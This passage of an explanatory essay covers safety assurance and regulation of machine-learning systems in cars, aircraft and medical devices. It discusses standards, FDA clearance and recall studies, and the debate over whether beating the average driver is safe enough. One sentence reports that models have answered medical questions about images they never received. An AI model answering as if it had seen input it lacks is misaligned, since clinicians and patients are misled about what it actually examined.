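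In the second stage, engineers turn a human category into something measurable. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct position. Engineers translate this into a rule that every box the model draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the person. They can test that rule, but a detector could satisfy it with every box it draws and still miss a child entirely. They also need requirements for misses, and somebody has to judge whether meeting all the requirements amounts to identifying pedestrians.

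AMLAS covers only the learned component. It assumes that other engineers have correctly determined what the whole system needs from that component, including how much risk is acceptable. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, covers the whole system. According to the National Academies committee, it calls for a detailed and evolving set of safety cases that document design decisions, risk assessments and tests. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate. A company has to choose its own target, defend it, and keep checking after release whether the assumptions behind its safety cases still hold. This makes the standard flexible enough for new technology, but much depends on the skill and independence of whoever reviews the safety cases.

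ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard on hazards that arise without a malfunction, addresses foresight most directly. It sorts situations by whether engineers know about them and whether the system behaves dangerously in them. The examples here are illustrative:

| | Known to the engineers | Unknown to the engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | A pedestrian on a marked crossing in daylight | A carnival costume that nobody tested but the detector recognises |
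| Hazardous | Thick fog, in which tests show that the detector misses people | A person carrying a mattress, whom the detector would miss but nobody has tested |

Engineers test the system in known hazardous situations, then change it or restrict its use until the risk is acceptable. They also search for unknown hazardous situations, for instance by driving in varied conditions, and can then address those they find in the same way. Finally, as Borg and colleagues describe the process, they estimate how likely the system is to meet a hazardous situation they have not found.

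That last estimate is the hardest part, and the Good–Turing method provides only one of the two numbers it needs. Suppose a fleet meets six new kinds of event a day, as in the earlier example, and behaves dangerously in one new kind out of 50. It would then meet an unknown hazardous situation about every eight days. The method estimates how often new kinds appear, but engineers get the one-in-50 figure from kinds they have already seen and can only assume that it holds for the rest.

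ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI components in road vehicles, including their data and their monitoring after release. It helps engineers organise the search for unknown hazards but, like the other standards, gives them no way to know when they have found enough.

### Aviation, roads and medicine

Aviation regulators mainly try to keep learned components out of unforeseen situations. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance of March 2024 covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. The model must also be frozen, meaning that it learns nothing after approval, so it cannot change in use and engineers can apply all their evidence to one version. In November 2025 the agency proposed more detailed specifications as a step towards formal rules.

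Freezing a model works less well for road vehicles than for aircraft. The National Academies committee argues that systems in open environments must keep adapting because they will meet new kinds of vehicles and objects. When they do, engineers have to collect examples of them, retrain the model and sometimes change how the vehicle responds. Aircraft operate in a much more controlled environment, with trained crews and few pedestrians, so a frozen model goes out of date more slowly.

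US road regulators accept more uncertainty at the start. No federal agency approves a car model before it goes on sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes and airbags. The road-safety regulator NHTSA collects crash reports from companies with automated vehicles, investigates suspected defects and can require recalls. Some states also require permits, which is how California could bar Waymo from its freeways. This system lets companies improve their software quickly, but it exposes the public to new faults before anyone has discovered them. It also works only for failures that somebody notices and reports, and a missed warning in a hospital may go unnoticed.

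The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, usually through its 510(k) pathway, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 668 of 691 AI devices cleared up to 2023 (96.7%) had taken this route, and that only six reported a randomised trial.

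Comparing a new system with an already accepted one avoids repeating work when the technology is familiar, but small losses can accumulate. Suppose the first program for detecting strokes finds 90% of them, and reviewers accept each new program if it comes within two percentage points of the one before. The fifth successor could find only 80%. If nobody tested whether the first program helped patients, the comparisons also can't show whether its successors do.

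When the FDA approves a device, it can also approve a predetermined change control plan for later updates. In the plan, the manufacturer describes which changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. A plan for a sepsis model might allow yearly retraining on each hospital's records, provided that the new version catches at least as many cases in every age group and misses very few that the old version caught. A change outside the plan may need a new review. This is a sensible compromise between a frozen model and unrestricted updates. The plan controls which changes the manufacturer makes, but retraining can still have unexpected effects inside the network.

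The European Union's AI Act of 2024 adds to the existing rules for medical devices. It classifies any AI medical device that already needs an outside assessment as high-risk, and requires risk management, suitable data and human oversight for it. The Act set these duties to start on August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2, 2028 at the latest. Cars and aircraft remain mostly under their own sectors' laws.

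### What is known about cleared medical devices

FDA clearance is weak evidence that a device improves patients' health. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025. The search linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials and 12 to a peer-reviewed publication. Three had a trial whose main measure was an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life.

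The other trials mostly measured diagnostic accuracy. Only nine of the 34 trials reported results for any subgroup of patients, so most could not reveal a failure that mainly affected one group, such as older women. In radiology, which accounts for 1,059 of the devices, the researchers found three trials.

The true number of outcome trials is probably somewhat higher. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registrations through links in the FDA's own summaries, which would miss many trials that began after clearance, although they also searched the medical literature by device name. Even if the search missed nine out of ten outcome trials, about 98% of the devices would have none. Not every device needs such a trial. A program that measures an organ's volume may only need to measure it correctly, but a program that decides which patients a doctor sees first needs more than accuracy, because more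 accurate alerts do not help if doctors ignore them or the treatment comes too late.

Recalls give some evidence of what goes wrong later. A recall does not necessarily mean that a device leaves the market, since the manufacturer may correct it with a software update. Two studies examined largely the same devices:

| | Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* | Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* |
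|---|---|---|
| Devices studied | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Timing | 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance | Median of 458 days from authorisation to recall |
| Association with missing clinical evidence | Odds of recall 2.8 times as high (95% interval, 1.6 to 4.7) | Rate of recall 1.39 times as high where information was missing (0.84 to 3.52) |

Lee, Kramer and colleagues counted 182 recalls of AI-enabled medical devices, with some devices recalled more than once. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delays or loss of function. The share of recalls that came within a year of authorization was about double that for 510(k) devices in general. This suggests that problems surfaced soon after hospitals began using the devices, and that a prospective trial might have caught them.

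The link between missing clinical studies and recalls is less certain than it appears from the first study. Ren and colleagues found that 7.8% of devices without a clinical study had a recall, compared with 2.6% of those with one, but the gap shrank once they accounted for other differences. For a typical radiology device with no earlier reports of problems, they estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, with widely overlapping margins of error.

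Hardware may explain part of this. Devices that combined software with equipment were recalled in 12.1% of cases, compared with 2.1% for standalone software. Some of the recalls of "AI devices" must therefore concern ordinary faults. Among recalled devices, the most frequently reported problem was people using the device in ways the manufacturer had not expected, which testing a model on stored images would not reveal.

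Recalls also undercount failures. Lee, Kramer and colleagues excluded software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, and a model that misses one more cancer in every 100 may never prompt a report. The two studies are good evidence that problems often appear early, but weaker evidence that more clinical testing before clearance would have prevented them.

### Generative AI in medicine

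A system that can write an answer to almost any question is especially hard to compare with an older device. In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use AI to produce text or other content. The paper states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and that it proposes no change in policy.

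The FDA would judge risk on two scales, how much the system does, from giving information to acting without supervision, and how badly a wrong output could harm someone, according to Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026). Functions that patients use may need tighter controls, because people without medical training are less likely to notice an error, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The poor results of people who consulted chatbots about medical scenarios support that concern.

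The agency is also considering a "competency-based" evaluation modelled on how doctors train and qualify. A system would first go through standard tests of its medical knowledge and safety. Clinical checks would follow, such as running the system on real cases without showing its answers to anyone treating the patient. After release, it might be retested periodically, and clinicians might review samples of its output.

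The comparison with doctors is useful for supervised practice but misleading for the examination that precedes it. An examination tests a sample of a doctor's knowledge, and examiners can assume the doctor also has ordinary human abilities, such as noticing that an X-ray is missing. They can't assume this of a model, since models have correctly answered medical questions about images they never received. Every copy of a model also has the same blind spots, which can therefore affect more patients than one doctor's would. Supervised practice on real cases is therefore more informative than an examination, and it should include enough unusual patients to expose these shared failures.

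Under the FDA's idea, reviewers would assess the final product for its intended use. This partly answers Khlaaf's objection that nobody can assess the risk of a general-purpose model without defining where it will operate. But people may use the product for something else, as they do with ChatGPT Health, and another company may control the model inside it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out that such a model can change without the product's owner knowing, after which the safety case no longer describes the system in use.

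The paper also considers accepting more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, which would bring medicine closer to the approach used for cars. Lenz, who advises device companies, says the FDA has been reluctant to make this trade in practice. Lenz also notes that the paper omits something more basic, which is how developers should write the requirements that would determine the pass marks. The problem of the missing specification therefore recurs for the product as a whole.

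The FDA had received more than 500 comments by the time RAPS published *GenAI*, and they conflict. Groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for safety and performance (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI during the fiscal year that began in October 2026, and to finalise broader guidance on AI devices that has been in draft since January 2025 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

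### Whether beating the average driver is enough

Each of these procedures needs a level of acceptable risk. Hawkins and colleagues suggest taking it from existing standards, from the people affected, or from the system that the new one would replace. For driverless cars, the obvious comparison is with human drivers.

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation argued in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) that waiting for nearly perfect driverless cars would lead to more deaths. They simulated many possible futures and compared allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them earlier saved more lives in nearly all of the simulated futures, in some cases hundreds of thousands, because the early cars prevented some deaths and experience on the road helped later versions improve sooner.

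Whether early use of driverless cars saves lives overall can depend on how the public reacts to crashes. Suppose the cars would replace driving that now kills 4,000 people a year. Cars that are 10% safer would save 400 lives a year, or 2,000 over five years. But early crashes might turn the public against the technology and lead to a two-year ban. If the cars had become 75% safer by then, the ban would result in 6,000 deaths that they would have prevented. Waiting would then save more lives if early use raised the chance of such a ban by more than about 33 percentage points. This calculation ignores any safety improvements gained from early use.

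A regulator also could not check in advance whether a car meets a 10% safety threshold. Showing even a 20% reduction in deaths would take roughly ten billion miles of driving, so the regulator would have to estimate the car's safety from less serious crashes, simulation and the company's safety case. If that estimate is too optimistic, a car believed to be 10% safer could easily be 10% more dangerous. Requiring a margin larger than 10% gives some protection against this mistake, which is a good reason to do so even if the only aim is to save lives.

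Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and the main author of UL 4600, objects to relying on the average at all. He and the legal scholar William Widen argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that a car can do better than the average and still be unacceptable if it shifts risk onto vulnerable people, drives negligently or has defects that would justify a recall.

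Suppose human drivers in a city kill 70 vehicle occupants and 30 pedestrians a year, and driverless cars would kill 40 occupants and 45 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by 15%, but pedestrian deaths would rise by 50%, and pedestrians don't get the comfort of the ride. Supporters of early use can reply that regulators should therefore also require that no major group be worse off, but needn't require near perfection. Waymo's cars injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, which suggests that a company can meet such a condition.

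The objection about avoidable failures is harder to settle with statistics. A driver with an excellent record still gets a ticket for passing a stopped school bus, and Koopman would hold a computer driver to the same duty of care. Judging a system by its average performance also gives a company little reason to fix a rare fault, because the fault barely changes the average.

The best argument against removing cars from the road for every fault is that people could go back to riding with worse drivers. If a fleet prevents 50 deaths a year and has a fault that causes two, grounding it for a year to repair the fault would allow 50 deaths in order to prevent two. But regulators can usually take a narrower step that keeps most of the benefit, such as ordering a repair by a deadline or barring the cars from some of the conditions they are approved for, as California did with freeways.

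When a fault can be repaired or avoided by restricting the service, Kalra and Groves disagree with Koopman less than they seem to. A regulator could reasonably decide whether to allow driverless cars by comparing them with human drivers, and then require companies to correct known faults in order to keep operating. The two views still conflict when a fault kills people, nobody can repair it soon, and the only way to avoid it is to stop the whole service. By Kalra and Groves's reasoning, the cars should then keep running as long as they save more people than they kill. In Koopman's view, the company would be knowingly exposing particular people to a danger that a careful driver would have avoided, and the lives saved elsewhere would not justify it.
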